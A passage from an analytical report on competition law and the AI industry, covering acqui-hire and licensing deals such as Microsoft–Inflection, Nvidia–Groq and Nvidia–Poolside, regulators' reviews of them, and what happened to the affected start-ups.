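The threshold made the case very hard to win, and it didn't account for how much customers could lose. A large company can always consider several projects without committing to any, so its internal documents will rarely show that one was clearly more likely than not to go ahead. The British approach described earlier would have been easier to satisfy because it gives weight to efforts to enter as well as to success. Even so, a suggestion that never became a plan might not have been enough.

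Meta completed the purchase in February 2023. In January 2026, as it cut jobs across its virtual-reality business, it stopped adding new workouts to Supernatural and left customers with the existing library. This doesn't show that the judge's forecast was wrong, although it looks bad for the decision to allow the deal. He had to decide whether Meta would have built its own app, and Meta was losing billions of dollars a year on virtual reality, so it might have abandoned that app too. Within might have kept making workouts if it had stayed independent, or it might have run out of money as interest in the headsets faded.

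### How much one outcome can prove

Break-up fees make it harder to learn from stopped deals. Adobe paid Figma $1 billion, about two and a half times Figma's yearly revenue when the companies agreed the deal. According to Axios' *Figma raises $1.2 billion, creating new playbook for summer IPO* (2025), the money meant Figma was in no rush to list on the stock market. Amazon paid iRobot $94 million, about a tenth of iRobot's sales in 2023. Figma was a much healthier company than iRobot anyway, but neither case shows how the target would have done without an offer.

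Market booms can distort the comparison even more. SoftBank was to receive more than half of Arm's price in Nvidia shares. Those shares would have been worth over $300 billion by the end of 2025, far more than the whole of Arm. SoftBank's gain would have come from demand for Nvidia's AI chips, whether or not the purchase harmed anyone who needed Arm's designs, so it doesn't show that Nvidia should have been allowed to buy Arm.

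Even without these complications, a target's success after a deal fails is weak evidence that the deal would have done harm. Large companies pay billions for start-ups that already look promising, so many of them should do well alone. Suppose an authority thinks a target has a 50% chance of becoming a serious competitor to the buyer, and that after a deal fails, 70% of future serious competitors prosper, compared with 50% of other targets. If this target prospers, the chance that it was a future serious competitor rises only from 50% to 58%.

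The five cases are not a fair sample either, since authorities challenge the deals that look worst to them and people remember the dramatic results. Studies of how mergers affect prices have a similar problem, because they tend to cover controversial mergers. Shishene Jing writes in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that there is little systematic research on what happens to fast-growing start-ups after a sale falls through. Jing proposes that venture capital funds, which have records of offers, funding and later results, should pay for such research. Because the funds have an obvious interest in the answer, Jing wants several of them to pool their money at an independent research centre.

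Until someone does this work, the most useful check is to compare specific predictions with what happened. The CMA said which products Figma might build and roughly when, so outsiders can see where it was right and wrong. They can learn much less from a forecast that only says a deal might harm innovation.

| Deal | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe and Figma | Figma would enter graphics and photo editing | Launched Draw in 2025 and added AI image tools | Largely right about entry; effect on Adobe unknown |
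| Adobe and Figma | Adobe would keep competing through XD or Spice | Stopped investing in XD and did not revive Spice | Doubtful, though the deal itself may have ended Spice |
| Nvidia and Arm | Nvidia would restrict competitors' access to Arm's designs | Arm grew alone, then began selling its own chips | Untestable, but independence worked well |
| Visa and Plaid | Plaid would challenge Visa in debit payments | Entered payments but remains a minor alternative to cards | Right about entry, too optimistic about its effect |
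| Amazon and iRobot | Amazon would disadvantage other makers of robot vacuums | iRobot went bankrupt in 2025 | Untestable; stopping the deal was probably a mistake |
| Meta and Within | The FTC expected Meta to build its own app; the court did not | Meta bought Within and stopped adding workouts in 2026 | Untestable, because the purchase removed Meta's reason to build one |

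## Microsoft and Inflection: a hiring deal reviewed as a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a Californian AI start-up, without buying the company. Hiring most of a company's key staff in this way is known as an acqui-hire. Inflection trained its own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and had built a chatbot called Pi on them. The CMA reviewed the deal as a merger, cleared it in September and published its full reasoning in October. Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) called the decision the first that a competition authority had published on an acqui-hire.

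### What Microsoft got and what stayed at Inflection

Two of Inflection's three founders moved to Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, became head of a new division called Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. One of them later became head of Microsoft's AI hub in London, according to *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* (Jackson, 2024).

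The companies also signed several contracts, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could keep using it and license it to others. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It increased a credit line it had already given Inflection, and some of the hired engineers agreed to help their old company through a transition period.

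The CMA removed the sums from the published text. RTTNews' *UK's Antitrust Regulator Clears Microsoft, Inflection AI Partnership* (2024) valued the deal at about $650 million. Other press reports attributed about $620 million of this to the licence and $30 million to the waiver of legal claims.

Inflection kept Pi, its users, its models and ownership of its technology. Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't want a second chatbot because it already had Copilot. Inflection appointed Sean White as its new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August it said it would limit free messages to Pi to save computing power.

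### When a team counts as a business

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" stop being separate. British law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so it need not be a company. But a buyer that acquires equipment and workers has not acquired an enterprise if it could have got the same benefit by finding them separately on the open market. The Supreme Court set this test in 2015, in a case about ferries that Eurotunnel had bought from the bankrupt operator SeaFrance. The CMA therefore has to ask whether the buyer gained something extra because the assets had already worked together.

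Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people in a free labour market. It said that each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that some staff stayed or went elsewhere. It said it had needed the licence only so that nobody could sue the recruits for using what they knew. It also said that Inflection still controlled its own products and that the recruits now worked on Copilot.

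The CMA replied that the economic substance mattered more than the legal form. Foundation models go out of date quickly, so a developer's code and patents soon lose their value without people who can improve them. The team was therefore the core of the business. Nearly all of the team had moved together, with its shared know-how and existing projects, and had kept developing consumer AI inside Microsoft. Microsoft would not have gained this continuity by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to form an enterprise even without the licence.

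The payments support the CMA's view. Employers don't normally pay a competitor's shareholders for permission to recruit its staff, and Microsoft made no offers until it had the waiver. Microsoft's objection would be stronger if it had hired fewer people. The CMA set no minimum share of staff that must move for a hiring deal to count as a merger, so a company that hires fifteen people from a team of sixty can't be sure whether it has carried one out. If every such hire risked a merger review, AI researchers would probably get fewer offers.

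### How Pi met the size test

Inflection's UK turnover was too small to give the CMA power to review the deal, so the CMA used a test based on shares of supply. The merging businesses must supply the same kind of product, together account for at least 25% of its UK supply, and increase their share by merging. The CMA has wide discretion over how to define the product category and how to measure shares.

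The CMA chose to measure shares by British visits to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024, as estimated by the web-traffic company SimilarWeb. Pi and Copilot each had between 0% and 5% of the visits, so together they had at most 10%. The deal qualified for review only because the CMA counted ChatGPT's 60% to 70% as part of Microsoft's share. It reasoned that Microsoft's 2019 investment in ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had given Microsoft "material influence" over the company, the lowest level of control that gives the CMA power to review a deal.

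Microsoft objected that the figures left out visits through apps and visits to many other chatbots. But a 60% share of visits to the 14 chatbots would fall below 25% only if the omitted visits were more than 1.4 times the visits counted.

This test depended heavily on the buyer. If a company without a popular chatbot had hired the same team at the same price, the CMA could not have relied on these figures. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review deals between companies whose products don't overlap. One company must have at least a third of the UK supply of some product and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other must have some link to the UK.

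### Why the CMA expected no serious harm

In the Phase 1 review, the CMA had to decide whether the deal had a realistic prospect of substantially reducing competition. It used the conditions before the deal as its counterfactual because nobody proposed another. It examined consumer chatbots and foundation models separately and treated both markets as global.

Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots and was much smaller than the ninth. Visits to it barely grew between January and April 2024, while many competitors grew substantially. Pi's main selling point was what Inflection called emotional intelligence, the ability to notice how users felt and respond warmly. There was no objective measure of this quality, and most competitors knew too little about Pi to rate it. Several said they were not concentrating on it or that other chatbots had it too. Microsoft regularly tracked other companies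 in its internal documents but rarely mentioned Inflection.

There was less evidence on foundation models because Inflection had only begun to approach business customers. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's model but thought competitors were improving faster. Another could not identify anything that made it stand out.

The CMA also heard evidence of Inflection's strengths. The company's latest model matched many competing models on common benchmarks and had needed less computing power to train than some of the leading ones. Two competitors named its team and leaders as an important strength. The CMA nevertheless concluded that Inflection did not compete closely with Microsoft and probably never would have.

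The case for clearing this deal was much stronger than the case for clearing Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Facebook's executives had discussed Instagram as a threat, while evidence from Microsoft's documents, Inflection's competitors and its potential customers suggested that hardly anyone saw Inflection as one. The CMA had less evidence about Inflection's future. Competitors offered none on whether Inflection could have made Pi stronger, and most of what the CMA learned about Inflection's difficulties is redacted in the published text.

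The CMA's finding also doesn't fully match the legal standard, because something unlikely can still be a realistic prospect. If Inflection had a 15% chance of becoming a strong competitor, for example, the CMA could have justified a longer investigation. But several better-funded labs would have remained, so losing even a promising competitor might not have been a "substantial" loss.

### What the team and Inflection did next

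The CMA's forecast was about an independent Inflection that kept its original team. That company no longer existed after March 2024, so later events can test the forecast only indirectly. Inflection's own record is weak evidence. White said in late 2024 that the company would stop competing to build the most advanced models, but by then it had lost the people who built them.

The team's record at Microsoft is more useful. In October 2024 Microsoft relaunched Copilot with a voice mode and a warmer manner. This made it more like Pi, which fits the CMA's finding that the team had continued its earlier work. In August 2025 Microsoft AI released a preview of MAI-1, the first foundation model it had trained entirely by itself. The model started at about 13th place on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Suleyman set up a "superintelligence" team that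 November, and in March 2026 Microsoft put another executive in charge of Copilot so that Suleyman could concentrate on models.

In its first two years at Microsoft, the team did not produce a leading language model or a chatbot to rival ChatGPT, despite having far more money and a place in Windows for its product. This supports the CMA's doubts about Inflection only weakly, because Microsoft could already sell products based on OpenAI's models, and its contract with OpenAI restricted its own work on the most advanced systems until October 2025. An independent Inflection would have had no such contract, but it would have had to raise billions of dollars.

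One of the CMA's narrower predictions, that competitors would copy Pi's features if consumers came to value them, has held up well. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained about losing the old model's warm personality that the company quickly brought it back for subscribers. These users valued the quality that Inflection had emphasised and were getting it from ChatGPT.

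### Was low use good evidence about the future?

The same traffic figures show how little a small audience can reveal about a team's prospects. The CMA published shares only as ranges:

| Chatbot | Share of UK visits, February 2024 | Share of UK visits, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Gemini | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Copilot | 0–5% | 0–5% |
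| Grok | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% | 0–5% |

Apart from Pi and Copilot, nine of the 14 chatbots had less than 5% of visits in February. They included Claude, which was in the same range as Pi, and Grok. By late 2026, Claude's maker, Anthropic, had some of the strongest models in the world. Grok's maker, xAI, also became a frontier lab. Predicting that each of the nine would stay small would usually have been right. But two in nine is far too many to dismiss such growth as fanciful, even though the sample is tiny and Microsoft chose the list.

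Growth was more informative than size. Claude's share rose in March, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, while Pi's stayed flat. But nobody can tell from traffic figures whether a team is a month away from a breakthrough or will never have one. A large audience can be misleading too. Character.ai was well ahead of Claude in February, but Google hired its founders that August.

The quality of a young lab's models, its computing power and its ability to raise money are better evidence of its strength than the size of its audience. On these measures, Inflection looked stronger than its traffic suggested. Investors had put in $1.3 billion in June 2023, at a valuation of about $4 billion, and it had worked with Nvidia on what it called one of the world's largest computing clusters. But Pi was free, and Microsoft argued that so few people used it that subscriptions were unlikely to pay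 for new models. Pi's low use was therefore better evidence that Inflection might run out of money than that its team was weak.

The clearance still looks right. The founders knew Inflection's prospects better than anyone and chose to leave, which suggests those prospects were weak, though Microsoft's offer may have been generous enough to draw them away regardless. The CMA could have tested its conclusion further by asking where the team would have gone otherwise. As with DeepMind, another large company might have hired the team, in which case blocking Microsoft would not have kept the team independent.

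### Why the EU never ruled on the deal

The Inflection deal fell below the European Commission's turnover thresholds, but Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states refer smaller deals to the Commission. From 2021 the Commission encouraged them to do so even when their own law gave them no power over the deal. Under this policy it reviewed and then prohibited the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a start-up with a blood test for cancer. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review that purchase, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Antitrust Bimonthly Bulletin* (2024).

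Seven member states had already asked the Commission to examine the Inflection deal, but the European Commission (2024) announced on 18 September, a day before its deadline, that all seven had withdrawn their requests. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, had been concerned that Microsoft was eliminating an innovative new entrant, but it could not review deals below the Dutch thresholds. The Commission still considered the deal a merger, partly because Inflection had moved into a different business, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

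Germany came closer to reviewing the deal because it has a threshold based on a deal's price. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded in November 2024 that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection. But German law also requires the target to have substantial operations in the country, which Inflection lacked, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCO Finds That Microsoft's Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024). In the United States, the FTC had been examining the deal since June 2024 and had not announced a result by March 2025, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025).

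The British, German and EU authorities therefore agreed that hiring a team could amount to a merger, but only the CMA ruled on how this deal would affect competition. If the CMA was right about Inflection, the EU lost little by not reviewing the deal. But the same rules could have kept the Commission from reviewing the loss of a much stronger lab.

### Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

Some EU countries can "call in" a deal below their usual thresholds if they think it threatens competition. In 2024 Italy used this power on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among the chips that train and run AI models. Italy then asked the European Commission to take the case. According to EU Reporter, the Commission agreed on 31 October. It approved the deal in December.

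Nvidia sued anyway, asking the EU's General Court in case T-15/25 to annul the Commission's decision to accept the referral because it allegedly breached the Illumina ruling (official notice, EUR-Lex). At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral an "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without new legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the national courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). Eight EU countries and Norway joined the case to support the Commission, while the American lobby group Chamber of Progress backed Nvidia (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*).

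The Commission's best argument is that Italy could review Nvidia's deal under its own law, unlike the countries that referred Illumina's deal. Nvidia's best argument is that companies can't plan around a power that depends on an official's view of the risk instead of a fixed threshold. The European Commission noted that it has won another Article 22 case, brought by the Luxembourg brewer Brasserie Nationale. That win doesn't settle the dispute over call-in powers, because Luxembourg, which made the referral, had no merger control law of its own.

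The General Court had not ruled by 18 June 2026. In an article published that day, Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority warned that a win for Nvidia could leave several countries reviewing the same deal at different times (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Gray said nine EU countries had call-in powers and another 12 were due to get them. Apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine had called in only one deal each, so companies have rarely faced the uncertainty Nvidia complains about.

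### Remedies when the asset is people

The CMA cleared the Inflection deal, so it did not have to design a remedy. When an authority finds that a completed purchase has harmed competition, it can usually order the buyer to sell the business. The CMA could have made Microsoft give up the licence, but it could not have made the researchers return to Inflection. If Microsoft had dismissed them, they might have gone to Google or started several companies of their own. Inflection might not have wanted them all back either, because by the time of the decision it had new managers and a different strategy.

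An authority has more power over the contracts between the companies. It could cancel the waiver, which would allow the start-up to sue over the hiring. But California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a Californian start-up might have a weak claim. An authority could also require the buyer to let the staff leave without losing bonuses or shares. Competitors could then recruit them more easily, but the staff might prefer to stay.

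Making the technology available to competitors would not help much either. Inflection could already license its models to anyone, and by the CMA's reasoning, such technology soon becomes outdated without the team.

A ban on hiring would be more effective but would harm the employees. If an authority barred the cloud company in the earlier example from hiring any of the start-up's sixty researchers for two years, the company would not get the team, but the researchers would lose what might be their best job offer. Another large company could still hire them, unless the authority banned that too.

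An authority has a better chance if it acts before the staff move, but it may learn of the deal too late. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) formally began on 16 July, almost four months after Microsoft announced the hiring, partly because the companies failed to answer information requests on time. Notifying the authority is voluntary in the UK, and some American deals have also gone ahead without notification, including Nvidia's licence and hiring deal with the chip start-up Groq. Even an early prohibition might not preserve the start-up as a competitor, because its founders would already have shown their staff and investors that they wanted to leave.

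## Nvidia and Groq: a licence and hiring deal that was not notified

On 24 December 2025 Groq, an American start-up that designs AI chips, announced a deal with Nvidia that resembled Microsoft's deal with Inflection but cost at least 25 times as much. Nvidia took a licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other members of its team. Groq's chips are built for inference, which means running a model that someone has already trained, as a chatbot does whenever it answers a question. (The company has no connection with xAI's Grok models.)

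The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can keep using its designs and license them to others. Groq said that it would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and that its cloud service, GroqCloud, would continue without interruption. Nvidia planned to build Groq's designs into its own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025).

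### Why reports give two prices

The head of an investment firm that had backed Groq told CNBC the deal was worth $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Nvidia's annual report gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

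Neither company has publicly explained the $3 billion difference. Ma, Kruppa and colleagues reported that the $20 billion might include later payments tied to what the hired staff achieve. Accountants usually treat payments for future work as wages and leave them out of the purchase price, which could explain the difference. With or without the $3 billion, Nvidia paid well over twice the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole of Groq a few months earlier.

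### What companies have to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers purchases of voting shares, assets, and controlling stakes in businesses that aren't corporations. The lowest threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). For deals between that figure and the $535.5 million threshold mentioned earlier, companies have to file only if they are large enough themselves. The thresholds were slightly lower when Nvidia signed, and the Groq deal was worth more than thirty times the higher one, but it was unclear whether Nvidia had bought anything that the Act covers.

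The FTC has long treated an exclusive patent licence as the acquisition of an asset if it shuts out everyone else, including the owner, because the owner has then given up nearly everything that made the patent valuable. In 2013 it extended this to exclusive drug licences that leave the owner with the right to manufacture the drug, and an appeal court upheld the change in 2015. Non-exclusive licences have generally not needed a filing, because the owner can keep using the technology and license it to a competitor.

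Hiring doesn't need one either, because a company doesn't own its employees. Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example wants the start-up's training method and its sixty researchers. It has to file and wait if it buys the start-up for $600 million. If it instead pays $600 million for a non-exclusive licence and offers all sixty researchers jobs, it can argue that it has nothing to report, although it ends up with the same method and people.

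An anti-avoidance rule limits this argument. If companies use a transaction or device to avoid reporting, the agencies disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for Toshiba's medical-equipment business, but a specially created company held the voting shares until authorities had reviewed the purchase. The Justice Department treated the arrangement as a device to avoid reporting, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million.

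### The power to challenge an unreported deal

WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* points out that the agencies can challenge a harmful deal even if nobody had to report it. Complying with the reporting rules therefore doesn't make an acquisition legal, and a company that fails to file a required report breaks the law even if the deal is harmless.

To challenge the Groq deal as a merger, an agency would still have to show that Nvidia had acquired shares or assets. Courts have read "assets" broadly in merger cases, but none appears to have decided whether a non-exclusive licence combined with a hired team qualifies. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which the FTC used against Meta, isn't limited to acquisitions, but an agency using it would have to prove that Nvidia has a monopoly.

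### Was it a merger in substance?

In a letter of 19 March 2026 to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that it was (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Nvidia has not published a detailed defence, but TNW's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* describes its likely answers.

The senators argue that Nvidia obtained everything important about Groq: its technology and the people who could improve it. Nvidia can reply that Groq still has its designs, its cloud service and its customers. Nvidia's accounts support the senators' argument. The company recorded only $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to identifiable assets. Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business.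 yennj12's *NVDA 10-K Deep Dive* (2026), an AI-generated analysis of the annual report, quotes Nvidia as attributing the goodwill mainly to the workforce. Accountants and competition lawyers define a business for different purposes, so the accounts don't settle the legal question, but they suggest that Nvidia paid mostly for a working team.

The next step in the argument is that Groq can no longer compete as it did. Other companies can still license its designs, but those designs will fall behind now that the people who made them work for Nvidia. The CMA reasoned in much the same way about Inflection. Nvidia can point out that Groq is still in business and that its engineers are free to work elsewhere. Investors, including Nvidia, still valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in August 2026. But that is about half its earlier value, and a company can earn money from a cloud service without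 developing chips that threaten Nvidia.

The senators also say that Nvidia appears to have chosen this structure to escape review. Nvidia could say that it needed only a licence and some engineers, not a cloud business. Such a deal can also close at once, while a significant American merger investigation takes about a year. Speed would be a good commercial reason for the structure, but it is hard to separate from a wish to escape scrutiny. Nvidia knew the risks of review because it had failed to acquire Arm after seventeen months of it. *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Nvidia had already spent more than $900 million in September 2025 to license technology from Enfabrica, another chip start-up, and hire its chief executive.

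The senators conclude from these claims that the anti-avoidance rule applies, which is the weakest step in their argument. Even if Nvidia wanted to avoid a review, the rule only requires the agencies to look at the substance of the deal. Nvidia can say that the substance was a non-exclusive licence and some job offers, neither of which companies have to report. The senators need a court to accept that the licence and job offers together amount to buying assets. They are probably right about the economics of the deal, but Nvidia has a serious legal defence.

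### Would Groq have held Nvidia back?

The senators said Nvidia had about 90% of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, the general-purpose chips that most companies use for AI. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq licensing deal, poaching startup's top execs* reported that Nvidia faced more competition in inference, where its challengers included AMD and the start-ups Groq and Cerebras. Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

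Groq claimed that its chips could be up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs, and one of its investors said customers found them faster and cheaper than anything from Nvidia. Both had an interest in saying so, so OpenAI's behaviour as a large customer is better evidence. OpenAI was reportedly considering Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. Even if OpenAI had never bought from Groq, a credible alternative could have helped it get a better price from Nvidia.

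However, Groq reportedly expected only about $500 million in revenue in 2025, while Nvidia's data-centre business made $193.7 billion in revenue in its 2026 financial year. Groq's chips were fast because they kept the model in memory on the chip itself, but each chip held so little that a large model needed hundreds of them. Cerebras, which had also built an unusual chip for fast inference, won an order from OpenAI worth more than $10 billion in January 2026. That makes it more plausible that Groq could have won a similar order, but it also means that customers still had an independent alternative.

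Nvidia announced an inference processor based on Groq's designs in March 2026 and later said that it was in full production. The deal was not a killer acquisition, because Nvidia did not shelve the technology. Customers may have got more of these chips, and sooner, than Groq could have supplied, but they now have to buy them from the company Groq was trying to undercut. The deal may have been a reverse killer acquisition if Nvidia would otherwise have designed a similar chip itself.

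Groq would probably have put pressure on Nvidia in jobs that need very fast answers, and much less elsewhere. But in a market this large, even a small chance of wider success would be worth a lot to customers. Suppose Groq had a 10% chance of forcing Nvidia to cut its data-centre prices by 2%. On sales of $193.7 billion, the expected saving would be nearly $390 million a year. These odds are invented, and they would not justify blocking the deal under a "more likely than not" test, but they would easily justify a few months of investigation. An authority could have asked Nvidia's executives why a licence and part of Groq's team were worth so much more than the whole company had been.

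### The Justice Department's investigation

The Justice Department began investigating shortly after the companies announced the deal, but the public learned of this only in September 2026. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cited *The New York Times*, the department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny and has sent the company a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The department does not appear to have announced a result.

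It could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, the report said. The maximum penalty for failing to file is a little over $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid for the deal. Nvidia reported net income of $59.7 billion for the three months to July 2026, and at that rate it earns $19 million in less than an hour.

A fine of that size would not deter a company that expected a review to delay the deal by a year or prevent it. A ruling against Nvidia would matter more as a precedent, because lawyers could no longer assure clients that a non-exclusive licence and a round of hiring need no filing. But Nvidia could easily afford to settle, as Canon and Toshiba did, and a settlement might not resolve whether such deals must be notified.

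### The FTC considers new rules

In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used acqui-hires to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He rejected a single rule for all such deals but said the FTC might issue guidance. WilmerHale reported that another commissioner, Mark Meador, warned that companies might hire skilled people mainly to keep them from competitors.

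The following month Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden urged both agencies to block or reverse any of these deals that broke the law. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they described the Groq deal and two similar deals by Meta and Google as de facto mergers. They also listed earlier inquiries, including the FTC's into Amazon's deal with Adept and the Justice Department's into Google's deal with Character.AI.

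In March the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* said that the two agencies had seen more unreported deals that in practice removed a competitor, including some that left the target "intact but not competitively viable". It asked the public whether the current rules adequately captured acqui-hires and some non-exclusive licences, and said the agencies were considering changes to cover them. Nvidia's lawyers could use that question in the Groq case, because the agencies will find it harder to argue that the rules already applied in December 2025 if they are still considering whether to extend them.

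The comment period closed on 26 May. In June Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC was still studying whether its tools were adequate, though it had become better at finding acqui-hires before the deals closed. He urged companies to stop looking for "clever ways to get around the antitrust laws" and promised them a fair review. He also said AI companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a rival.

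A court could also strike down any new rule. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a new notification form that required more documents and written descriptions of how the companies' businesses overlapped. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026 because the FTC had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). The FTC appealed, but on 19 March the appeal court refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The agencies went back to the old form, although companies may still use the newer one.

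Neither form would have revealed the Groq deal, because companies don't fill in a form when they think they have nothing to report. But the ruling makes it harder to extend the reporting duty to such deals. Companies often sign non-exclusive licences and hire from competitors, and most of these deals are harmless. The FTC would need evidence that finding the few harmful ones was worth the cost of all the other filings, and it has little because companies don't report these deals.

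### Nvidia's later deal with Poolside

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, the system that the start-up Poolside used to build its AI models for writing software. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and agreed to invest $1 billion in the company, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*.

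| | Groq, December 2025 | Poolside, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the deal | $17 billion or $20 billion | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment |
| Technology licensed | Designs for inference chips | Software for building AI models |
| Staff | Founder, president and other team members | Offers to 109 people |
| Leadership afterwards | New chief executive | The three founders stayed |
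| Competition at stake | A rival supplier of inference chips | A rival developer of open models |

Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire. The founders' decision to stay supports that claim. But its chief executive had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers had worked on the company's models, so the 109 offers may have covered nearly all of its technical staff.

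The case that this deal harmed competition is weaker than the case against the Groq deal. Nvidia develops its own open models, called Nemotron, but earns its money mainly from chips. Poolside was also struggling to keep up. It told investors that it had failed to raise $2 billion in time to pay for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, and that competing at the frontier the following year would take a far larger cluster. Poolside was explaining a $6 billion payout to its investors, so it had reason to stress how poor the alternatives were, but losing the cluster was a real setback. An authority could reasonably have expected Poolside to stop competing at the frontier even without the deal.

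Nvidia might separately have to report its $1 billion investment, because the Act covers purchases of voting shares. At the agreed valuation of $12 billion before the investment, it would buy about 7.7% of Poolside. The Act exempts stakes of up to 10% if the buyer holds them solely as an investment, but a company that also licenses Poolside's software and hires its engineers may not qualify. Filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia made one. Nvidia agreed the deal about two months after Ferguson had asked companies to stop using such structures.

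## What became of the companies whose teams were hired away

A start-up that sells a licence and loses its team still exists, so outsiders can watch what it does next. Four companies besides Inflection and Groq made such deals in 2024 and 2025. Senator Warren's office published most of the terms below.

| Start-up and buyer | Terms | Who left | State of the remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, Amazon, June 2024 | Licence, reportedly about $330 million | Co-founders and other staff | Kept its business product; little public news since |
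| Character.AI, Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion, non-exclusive licence | Both founders and about a fifth of the staff | Bankrupt in October 2026, with a sale awaiting court approval |
| Scale AI, Meta, June 2025 | Over $14 billion for a 49% stake | Chief executive and other top staff | Losing customers and cutting pay in late 2025 |
| Windsurf, Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion, non-exclusive licence | Chief executive, co-founder and research staff | Sold to Cognition in July 2025 |

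### Character.AI after Google

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and started Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with AI characters. Google hired both back in the 2024 deal, as Quartz (2026) reported. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

Character.AI then gave up developing its own foundation models and adapted open-weight ones, which anyone can download. According to the chief executive's sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court, cited in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), monthly subscription income rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, when adverts added another $2.5 million. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

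In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand. Of the 86 staff at the end of that month, 66 accepted jobs at Disney, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with $59.4 million in the bank, enough for about seven months of losses. Disney also agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence. This was the second time in just over two years that Character.AI had lost a team and licensed its technology, and the price was less than 1% of the first.

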